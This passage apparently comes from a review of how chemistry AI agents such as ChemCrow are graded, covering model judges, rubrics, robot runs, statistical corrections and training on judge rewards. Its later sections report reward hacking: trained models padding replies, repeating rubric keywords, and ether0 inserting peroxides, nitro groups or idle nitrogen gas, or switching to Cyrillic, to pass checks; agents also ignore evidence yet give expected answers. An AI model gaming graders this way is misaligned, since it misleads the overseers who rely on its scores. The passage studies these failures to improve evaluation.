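A grader can use a reaction predictor to check whether a reaction is likely to work. The predictor is a program, usually a neural network trained on published reactions, that takes a set of reactants and returns the likely product.

ChemCrow's reaction predictor, its synthesis planner and the tool that runs its robot all use RXN4Chemistry, a service from IBM Research. The planner and the predictor also use the same type of neural network. A grader that used this service to check ChemCrow's plans might approve reactions that the service had wrongly proposed.

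Suppose 10 of 100 proposed steps would fail in the laboratory. A grader that shared all of the planner's errors would pass all ten, while a separate predictor that wrongly approved 20% of failing reactions would pass only two. Shared errors would also bias a comparison with plain GPT-4 toward ChemCrow, because the grader would overlook ChemCrow's mistakes but not those of GPT-4, whose plans don't come from the service. A GPT-4 judge may have the opposite bias.

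Using a predictor from another developer solves only part of the problem, because many predictors were trained on the same public collection of patent reactions, which includes few failed reactions. Two predictors may therefore both overestimate the chance that the same step will work.

A check also stops being independent once the agent can see the result. *ReTRACE* (2026) describes a planning agent in which a language model coordinates chemistry tools inside a deterministic program and learns from their feedback. This feedback may well produce better routes, but an agent that revises its plan until the checks pass will pass them whether or not the route works. The grader therefore needs at least one check that the agent has not used.

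### Judges that call tools

A grader can give the tools to the model judge instead of running the checks beforehand. Baker, Adu-Ampratwum and colleagues (2025) do this in *LARC* for constrained retrosynthesis, which means planning backwards from a target molecule under a restriction on the route. They argue that specialised tools give a language-model evaluator a factual basis for its decisions.

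With tools, EvaluatorGPT could have looked up the structures in GPT-4's Takemoto plan and counted the nitrogens. But it would have had to check the plan in the first place, choose the right tool and read the output correctly, and ChemCrow sometimes misread correct tool output.

LARC's subtitle gives human-level planning as the goal, but good planning does not prove that the judge is accurate. A planner that tries many routes can find a good one even if its judge is often wrong about individual routes. The judge therefore needs to be tested separately against chemists' grades.

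*Apodex 1.1* (2026) leaves less to the judge's discretion. The developer's internal test has 97 tasks from chemistry, materials science and other fields. Fixed rules check whatever a program can check, and GPT-5.6 Sol answers the remaining qualitative questions against a rubric. A separate program then calculates the grade, so the judge can't disregard a failed check just because the rest of the work reads well.

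An agent passes a task only if it gets full marks. The two best systems, one of which also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 20.6% of the tasks. A strict pass mark suits synthesis plans, where one bad step can ruin the rest, but it fails a plan with one small omission just as it fails one that is wrong throughout.

### Answer keys and closed questions

Grading is easiest when a question has one short, correct answer. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that has a section of such questions, written by former medallists and national coaches from the international science olympiads. A chemistry question might describe five unknown compounds by their reactions and molar masses and ask for their structures. GPT-5 grades each answer by comparing it with the key.

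Comparing an answer with the key requires little chemical judgment, but differences in notation can still cause errors. In one sample question, the first unknown compound is furfural, which a model could also call furan-2-carbaldehyde or write as a SMILES string, so the key gives several notations. Software that converts every answer into a structure could make this comparison more reliably than a language model.

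Closed questions are easy to grade and leave little room for style bias. Their main weakness is that they don't suit tasks with many good answers, such as most synthesis requests. They can also become too easy for new models within a few years. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, in November 2023, when the expert baseline was 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

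A correct answer also doesn't show that an agent used the data it received. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested this by changing the data behind questions about cells and genes. Harmless changes, such as shuffling the order of the cells, altered the answers no more often than rerunning the agents did. When the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, agents based on Claude models still received 77% of the credit. Some of these agents reported that the data no longer supported an answer but still gave the expected one.

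The researchers also reversed the evidence so that it supported a different answer. The agent followed the new evidence in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. A test that includes both versions of a question can expose agents that answer from memory, though someone has to prepare the second version and confirm that its answer is different.

### Rubrics written by experts

The other part of FrontierScience has open-ended research problems, each with a 10-point rubric and a pass mark of seven. Each problem should take a researcher at least three to five hours. Scientists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote the problems, and at least two other experts reviewed each one. OpenAI published 60 of the problems, including 20 in chemistry.

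One chemistry problem asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms affects a nickel phthalocyanine, a dye with a large ring. A criterion in its rubric gives a full point for explaining that certain NMR signals in a 16-electron version of the ring reveal an antiaromatic current, and linking this to the electronic structure. An answer that describes the signals without making the connection gets half a point. The rubric's author has already written down what the spectrum means, so the judge only has to check whether the answer makes the same point.

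GPT-5 graded all the answers, although it passed only 25% of these research problems itself. Wang and colleagues report that its judgments did not differ meaningfully from human ones when it used the rubrics. This suggests that a rubric can help a model grade work it could not do, much as the expert answers helped GPT-4o grade questions it had failed.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, about 18 per task, for *PRBench*, which covers law and finance. Each criterion had to cover one point, be true or false, and contain all the information needed to apply it. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

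Two experts and three model judges then applied the rubrics to answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks:

| Grader | Average Cohen's kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

Two of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, which was only moderately. If half of the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.589 would mean that the two experts gave different verdicts on about one criterion in five, even though the criteria were supposed to be objective. A chemical criterion such as "the starting amine is diethylamine" should cause less disagreement than one about the quality of legal advice, but these figures don't show how much less.

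Grades based on a rubric also reflect the priorities of the people who wrote it. In *CLINB*, Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025) collected questions that users had asked a climate chatbot. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each question from earlier answers and people's preferences among them. Senior climate scientists then corrected the drafts and had to add missing details, such as scenarios in which warming temporarily exceeds a target. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the corrected rubrics to compare answers from several systems.

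The judge ranked GPT-5 first of seven systems. A larger group of experts, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, compared answers from the top five and ranked GPT-5 last. The senior scientists reviewed 72 of the disputed comparisons and mostly sided with the judge, ranking GPT-5 second. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the larger group had grown used to the style of Gemini's answers while preparing the data. That group also marked GPT-5 down for a lack of images, which the senior scientists considered less important.

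This result supports the judge less than it appears to. The senior scientists had finalised the rubrics that the judge used, so both applied the same standards. The ratings from the 72 comparisons also have margins of error of more than 100 points, about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and the system ranked above it.

### Errors that a rubric misses

A rubric can miss any error that its author did not foresee. For example, Wang and colleagues print part of a sample answer to the phthalocyanine problem. The answer claims that electron-donating groups lower the energy of the molecule's lowest empty orbital, when they generally raise it. None of the criteria on NMR signals, light absorption, redox behaviour and reactivity would penalise this claim.

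The same rubric does expose another weakness. The sample answer discusses rings with 20 or 22 electrons, but the rubric gives points for discussing rings with 16 and 17. A judge that rewarded the answer's tidy headings and confident tone might overlook the difference, but one that followed the rubric would have no basis for awarding those points.

A chemist writing a rubric for GPT-4's Takemoto plan might have included one criterion about the two halves of the thiourea and another about the stereochemistry, but few would think to add that no step should make a compound from itself. A general criterion, such as "every step is chemically possible", would cover this error but would again leave the judge to check the chemistry.

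Rubrics may also become less useful as models change. Huebscher and colleagues based theirs on common errors in earlier answers and found that the rubrics did not generalise well to other models. A new chemistry agent might avoid all the errors in the rubric and make different ones. Its developers could have chemists read a sample of its answers without the rubric, then add criteria for any new errors they find.

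Adding up points can also hide an error that the rubric does catch. Experts on PRBench could weight a criterion from −10 to 10, with the lowest weights reserved for errors that make an answer invalid or harmful. In an invented rubric for a synthesis plan, the positive criteria might total 40 points. A plan that earned 38 points and lost 10 for a fatal step would still score 28 out of 40, or 70%, enough to pass on FrontierScience's scale. A fatal error should fail the plan regardless of its other points.

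Software can easily fill some of these gaps. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) classifies the research part of FrontierScience as having expert rubrics but no deterministic verifiers (checks with a fixed result). For synthesis plans, a program could check the structures and atoms while a rubric covers strategy and explanation. CLINB already does a simple version of this by checking whether the links in an answer lead to real pages and giving the judge the result. Between 10% and 25% of the references were invented. The link check is limited because up to half of the sources were inaccessible, and a real page may not support the claim that cites it.

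### What the four robot runs tested

Running a synthesis can reveal problems that no rubric or program caught. Bran and colleagues used IBM's RoboRXN platform to make DEET and the thiourea catalysts named after Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto. In all four runs, they matched a mass signal to the intended product.

The four successful runs tested only two types of reaction. All three catalysts were made by combining an amine with an isothiocyanate, and the isothiocyanate was the same each time. Even if the four runs had been independent tests, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40%.

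The researchers also report no yields for these four products, so the runs do not show how much of each formed. They report no NMR spectra either, and one for DEET could have ruled out the version with its methyl group in the wrong position.

The robot's platform rejects procedures that it can't carry out, with errors such as "not enough solvent", and ChemCrow revises the procedure until the platform accepts it. The robot therefore did not always run the first version of a plan. These revisions are useful evidence that ChemCrow can handle practical instructions, but a successful run validates only the final procedure, which may differ from the one a grader read.

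A run also provides little evidence about ChemCrow's reasoning. The planning tool had written the procedure for Takemoto's catalyst, and the chemicals would have reacted the same way even if ChemCrow had explained the reaction incorrectly. The runs did not compare ChemCrow with GPT-4 either, since the robot did not carry out GPT-4's plans.

A failed run would be just as hard to interpret, because damp solvent or an impure reagent can make a reaction fail even when the plan is sound. Repeating the reaction can help rule out such causes, but it takes time. The reactions that made DEET and Schreiner's catalyst each ran for an hour, and the other two ran for 24 hours each, not counting preparation and analysis. Laboratory work is therefore best reserved for plans that have passed quicker checks and for cases where chemists disagree.

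Experiments can also test a prediction about a product. ChemCrow trained a statistical model to suggest a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of a particular colour, with a target wavelength of 369 nanometres. Chemists made the suggested molecule by hand in two steps and identified it by NMR and mass measurements. It absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres, 33 nanometres below the target. Bran and colleagues describe this as approximately the desired property.

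### Grading the trace

To assess an agent's reasoning, a grader has to read its trace, the record of its thoughts, tool calls and results. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested agents in eight areas, including synthesis planning and identifying unknown substances. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

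The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, then mark how these steps were connected. This allowed them to search for patterns such as a hypothesis without a test:

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| It made a claim without testing it | 53% |
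| It changed its view after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that 619 traces were labelled and that the 68% includes any trace in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. Longer traces have more opportunities for this, and some of the ignored results may not have mattered. The 26% of traces in which the agent changed its view after contrary evidence doesn't measure how often agents changed their minds when they should have, because some traces may have contained no contrary evidence.

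Agents that ignored evidence did not always reach a wrong result. Agents ignored evidence most often in tasks with a set procedure, in 82% of traces, yet the best agents came close to full marks on some of those tasks. In tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents ignored evidence less often, in 60% of traces, but did worse. A trace grade therefore can't replace an answer grade.

The trace matters most when someone plans to rely on the agent again. Agents had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of four to six repeated attempts at identifying dissolved ions and working out structures from spectra, so one correct answer was a poor guide to the next. Kevin Jablonka, who co-wrote the study, told Science News that scientists can't usually trust a result unless they also trust the process behind it.

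Using a model to label traces brings back some of the problems of a model judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled its own traces as well as those of the other models. On 25 traces that people also labelled, it agreed with them 95.7% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but 25 traces is a small sample, and agreement on individual labels doesn't show how accurately the method finds a pattern that depends on several labels and the links between them.

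The thoughts in a trace may not be what produced the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who was not an author of the study, compares a model's written reasoning to someone who makes the sounds of exercise on the phone to a fitness trainer without doing any. Tool calls and their results are more dependable evidence because the software records them as they happen.

A grader can easily compare the agent's claims with these records. In the Takemoto task, this would have revealed the safety warning that ChemCrow left out of its answer. In the catalyst task, a program could have caught the false "trans-alkene" by checking the phrase against the SMILES string that the tool returned.

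## What a biased judge does to rankings and training

Any grader used at scale will pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. These errors distort a comparison most when they affect some systems more than others.

### How judge errors reverse a ranking

A judge passes some right answers and some wrong ones, so the pass rate it reports is a sum of two parts:

observed pass rate = (share correct × true-pass rate) + (share wrong × false-pass rate)

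The true-pass rate is the share of right answers that the judge marks as correct. Suppose an agent gets 70% of its tasks right, a plain model gets 40% right, and the judge passes 90% of the right answers from both. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the wrong answers:

| Wrong answers that the judge passes | Agent's observed pass rate | Plain model's observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|
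| 50% from each system | 0.63 + 0.15 = 78% | 0.36 + 0.30 = 66% |
| 20% from the agent, 80% from the plain model | 0.63 + 0.06 = 69% | 0.36 + 0.48 = 84% |

If the judge has the same true-pass and false-pass rates for both systems, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between those rates. Here the difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the true gap of 30 points shrinks to 12, but the agent stays ahead. Such a judge can reverse the order only if it is more likely to pass a wrong answer than a right one.

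If the judge passes 20% of the agent's wrong answers and 80% of the plain model's, the plain model leads by 15 points. This could happen if the plain model's wrong answers were more fluent than the agent's. A smaller gap can also reverse the order. With the agent's rate still at 20%, the plain model leads once the judge passes more than 55% of its wrong answers. The plain model is the weaker system, so it also has more wrong answers that could pass, twice as many as the agent.

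### Correcting the pass rate

The share wrong is 1 minus the share correct, so the equation can be rearranged to recover the true accuracy:

share correct = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

For the agent, this gives (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.49 / 0.70, or 70%. For the plain model, it gives (0.84 − 0.80) / (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.04 / 0.10, or 40%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to model judges and estimates the two error rates from answers that people have also graded.

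When the divisor is small, small errors change the corrected estimate a lot. For the plain model the divisor is 0.10, so an error of one point in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten points, compared with only 1.4 points for the agent. Errors in the false-pass rate also affect the estimate. If the plain model's false-pass rate, as estimated from the experts' sample, were 78% instead of 80%, the model's estimated accuracy would be 50%, and at 82% it would be 25%.

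Measuring an 80% rate to within two points requires about 1,500 wrong answers, and the plain model would have to write about 2,600 answers to produce that many. If a team's chemists had graded all of those, the team would already know the model's accuracy and would not need the judge.

Experts have to grade a sample from every system in the comparison, and the judge's error rates have to be kept separate for each system. In the invented example, applying the agent's rates to the plain model gives a corrected accuracy of (0.84 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 91%, and the plain model's false lead grows from 15 points to 21. Pooling equal samples from the two systems is even worse. The judge passes 60% of the pooled wrong answers, and the corrected accuracies come out at 30% for the agent and 80% for the plain model.

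### A reversal on biology questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam set. Two judges then read each model's reasoning, without its final answer letter, and decided whether it led to the right answer. The exam's answer key showed which answers were correct.

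| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Pass rate from Mistral Large | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Pass rate from Gemma 4 31B | 66.7% | 78.2% |

Both judges put the weaker model ahead by more than 11 points. Unlike in the invented example, the main cause was how they graded right answers. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. It also passed 61% of Qwen's wrong answers and 65% of Gemma 3's, which slightly favoured Gemma 3. A team that tested only whether the judge caught wrong answers would have missed the problem.

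Gemma 4 31B also passed 75% of Gemma 3's right answers, so the cause may be the answers rather than either judge. Gemma 3 may sometimes have reached the right letter through thin or faulty reasoning. The judges were told to assess the reasoning, so some of these rejections may have been fair even though they count as errors against the answer key.

Fiedler then corrected the scores using the judge's error rates on Qwen alone, as a team might do if it had expert grades only for an older system. With Mistral Large as judge, this increased Qwen's false lead from 12.7 points to 33. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the false lead, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from Qwen ahead by 64 points to Gemma 3 ahead by 53. The interval was so wide because the correction for Gemma 3 involved dividing by only about 0.09, which magnifies sampling error.

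Judges' rankings of closely matched models call for even more caution. On maths questions, the two models' accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but both judges put Qwen ahead by about four points, with 95% intervals that excluded a tie.

### Combining expert and judge grades

The Rogan–Gladen correction starts from the judge's pass rate. Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the experts' grades and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to a 2023 paper and lists many later uses in AI evaluation. For a pass rate, a refined version called PPI++ calculates

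estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the plain model writes 1,000 answers. The judge grades all of them, and chemists grade 100 chosen at random. The chemists pass 43 of the 100. The judge passes 86% of that sample but 84% of all the answers, so the sample may be slightly better than the rest. With λ = 1, the estimated pass rate is 43% minus that 2-point difference, or 41%. The judge's general leniency cancels out because it raises both of the judge's pass rates.

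The weight λ depends on how well the judge separates right from wrong answers. In Fiedler's approximation, the best weight is

λ ≈ share correct × share wrong × (true-pass rate − false-pass rate) / [observed rate × (1 − observed rate)]

This gives a λ of about 0.69 for the agent in the invented example and 0.18 for the plain model. The adjustment to the plain model's estimate therefore shrinks from 2 points to about 0.4, and the estimate stays close to the chemists' 43%. If a judge could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all, λ would be zero and its grades would have no effect.

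Such a judge also saves little expert work. Even with unlimited judge grades added, 100 expert grades would be as informative as about 102 expert grades alone for the plain model, and about 190 for the agent. With 100 expert grades for each system, adding the judge would narrow the margin of error on the gap between the two systems from about 13 points to 11.5, and a 30-point gap would be clear with or without the judge.

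*The RAT* (2026) reports a similar limit for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had a high false-pass rate, and the paper concludes that even a large number of GPT-4o-mini's grades could not replace a modest amount of human grading.

In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Because the judges were so weak, the estimates depended mostly on the questions with known answers. There were at most 239 of these per model, and they may not have been typical of the rest.

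Judges can contribute more if researchers use them selectively. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. GPT-5.2 agreed with the voters 68% of the time. The researchers trained a program to predict where the two would agree, then used its predictions to filter the judge's verdicts. A chemistry team could try the same approach, giving the judge more weight on standard syntheses than on untried reactions.

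The expert sample should be random. If chemists graded only suspicious-looking answers, the estimate would be too low unless the calculation accounted for how those answers were chosen. Chemists can still inspect suspicious answers separately, as long as those grades stay out of the estimate. The sample size depends on the precision a study needs, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to calculate it. Sampling would not have helped with ChemCrow's 13 graded tasks, which were few enough for the chemists to grade them all.

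### Choosing among answers

Developers also use judges to choose which answer a user sees. In the invented example with unequal false-pass rates, suppose users see only the answers that the judge passes. The share of correct answers rises from 70% to 91% for the agent (63 of every 69 passed answers), but only from 40% to 43% for the plain model (36 of every 84).

Generating more candidates can make the result worse. Imagine a model whose answers are right 40% of the time, wrong but persuasive 10% of the time and obviously wrong the other 50%. The judge gives them 8, 9 and 4 points respectively, and the user gets the answer with the highest grade:

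| Number of candidates | User gets a right answer | User gets a persuasive wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 30 | 4% | 96% |

A few candidate answers help because the judge rejects the obvious mistakes. With many candidates, at least one persuasive wrong answer is likely to appear, and the judge ranks it first whenever it does. The grades are plausible, since EvaluatorGPT gave a 9 to the impossible acetaminophen route in the April preprint and an 8 to the standard one.

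### Training on a judge's grades

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the grader is a model judge and it accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces that answer as strongly as a right one. Wrong answers that the judge detects become rarer, so a growing share of the remaining errors may be ones it cannot detect.

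The judge's score can then rise without any improvement in the chemistry. If the agent in the invented example still got 70% of its tasks right, but the judge passed 80% of its wrong answers instead of 20%, its observed score would climb from 69% to 87%. Error rates measured before training could no longer be used to correct the score, so experts would have to grade new answers.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's grade as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. In this description, reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias while true quality stalls or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training a model too hard against a learned reward eventually lowers its score from a more trustworthy grader.

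Models trained against a model judge can learn to exploit its weaknesses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a small Qwen model judged the replies during training. The trained models began to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns of the conversation and put several alternative replies in brackets. The researchers added a reward based on length, but other exploits appeared. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to fool with these replies, but the models had been trained against the Qwen judge. A model trained against Claude might have learned to exploit different weaknesses.

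*RLSR* (2025) likewise reports that small judges accepted answers with misleading calculations and deceptive formatting, while GPT-4o resisted them. The tasks involved formal reasoning, where a judge can often check an answer by calculation, so the result is weaker evidence that GPT-4o would resist a persuasive but impossible synthesis.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit. They trained a small model on maths problems, using judges that compared its answers with a reference. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates to get each kind's exposure. If 2% of a model's answers are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 1.2%. If another kind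 makes up only 1% of answers but the judge accepts 90% of those, its exposure is 0.9%.

The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-pass rate in only six. The flaws were very rare in the original model's answers, so the researchers planted them in an earlier stage of training. In three runs without planted flaws, the model did not exploit any.

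Fluent but impossible syntheses are probably not so rare in a plain model's answers. If the pattern holds for chemistry, developers should worry most about common errors that the judge often accepts, even if it accepts some rarer errors more often.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how safe it was to use in training. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges that were 97.9% and 93.3% accurate on the model's own answers. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one.

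Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with other answers to the same question. Many answers to an easy question pass, so a false pass has little advantage. On a hard question, a false pass may be the only pass in the group, and training then reinforces it strongly. In chemistry, the hard questions are probably also hard to grade.

A rubric does not remove the problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that learn to repeat a rubric's keywords, for example by stating that they have ensured safety, without doing the work. A judge that looked for a safety statement could have rewarded GPT-4 for writing "after checking" in the nerve-agent task.

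### ether0 and rewards from software

Chemistry also offers rewards that do not depend on a model judge. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) used them to train ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model from the research organisation FutureHouse. Andrew White, one of the study's leaders, also co-authored the ChemCrow paper.

The training set had 640,730 problems, each with a molecule or a reaction as its answer. In the main training phases, the model received a reward of 1 if its answer had the right format and met the conditions of the task, and usually 0 if not. Software checked the answers, for example by counting a molecule's atoms when the task gave a formula, or by comparing the chosen option in a multiple-choice question with the experimental result.

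For a one-step synthesis, every starting material had to be in a catalogue of purchasable compounds, and a reaction predictor called the Molecular Transformer had to predict that the reaction would give the target. GPT-4's phenol route to acetaminophen would almost certainly have failed this check, however fluently GPT-4 explained it.

The training worked well on these tasks. ether0 scored higher than the general-purpose and chemistry models in the comparison on every category of question without multiple-choice options. But the model also found ways to satisfy the software without giving a useful answer. Narayanan and colleagues report several:

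| Reward or check | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Match a required number of oxygen atoms | Inserted peroxides, which contain linked oxygen atoms and are often unstable |
| Make a molecule more soluble | Added hydrazines, which contain linked nitrogen atoms and are often toxic |
| Propose a plausible molecule that meets the task's conditions | Used too many nitro groups, which are real but often undesirable in drugs |

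The show notes for White's Latent Space interview describe further loopholes. Some answers included compounds with six nitrogen atoms, which a *Nature* paper that year showed to be possible under extreme conditions. In others, the model added nitrogen gas, which can be bought but took no part in the reaction, or used an acid–base reaction to move a single atom. White closed the loophole by building a large catalogue of purchasable compounds.

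To keep out implausible molecules, the researchers required every ring, and every atom with its near neighbours, to have appeared in a known molecule. They had tried hand-written rules, machine-learning models and a standard score for drug-likeness, but the model learned to pass these checks with implausible molecules. The stricter check also rejects any sound molecule with a new type of ring, so it lowers the true-pass rate along with the false-pass rate.

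The nitro groups passed even this check. The researchers therefore removed many of the answers with these groups from a later training set and, near the end of training, added a bonus for correct answers without them.

These loopholes were easier to find and fix than a judge's bias toward persuasive prose, because excess peroxides or nitro groups are visible in the structures and a program can count them. FutureHouse also released the reward code, so other researchers can look for loopholes the team missed.

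Narayanan and colleagues used model judges to filter training examples rather than to set rewards. Gemini 1.5 Pro removed a few examples with flawed reasoning before the first stage of training. Between two later stages, GPT-4.1 checked whether the written reasoning was relevant and readable, with instructions not to assess its scientific accuracy. Filtering out the bad examples raised later test scores by a few percentage points. But after GPT-4.1 removed reasoning with Arabic characters, the model being trained began to use Cyrillic ones, so the researchers added a software rule to detect other alphabets.

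Some of the software rewards also relied on predictions rather than experiments. On ether0's test of reaction prediction, the Molecular Transformer was right only 64.1% of the time. It may have been more accurate on the synthesis tasks, because the researchers built the targets for those tasks from a set of reliable reactions. But whenever it wrongly predicted that a reaction would work, the training rewarded ether0 for proposing that reaction.
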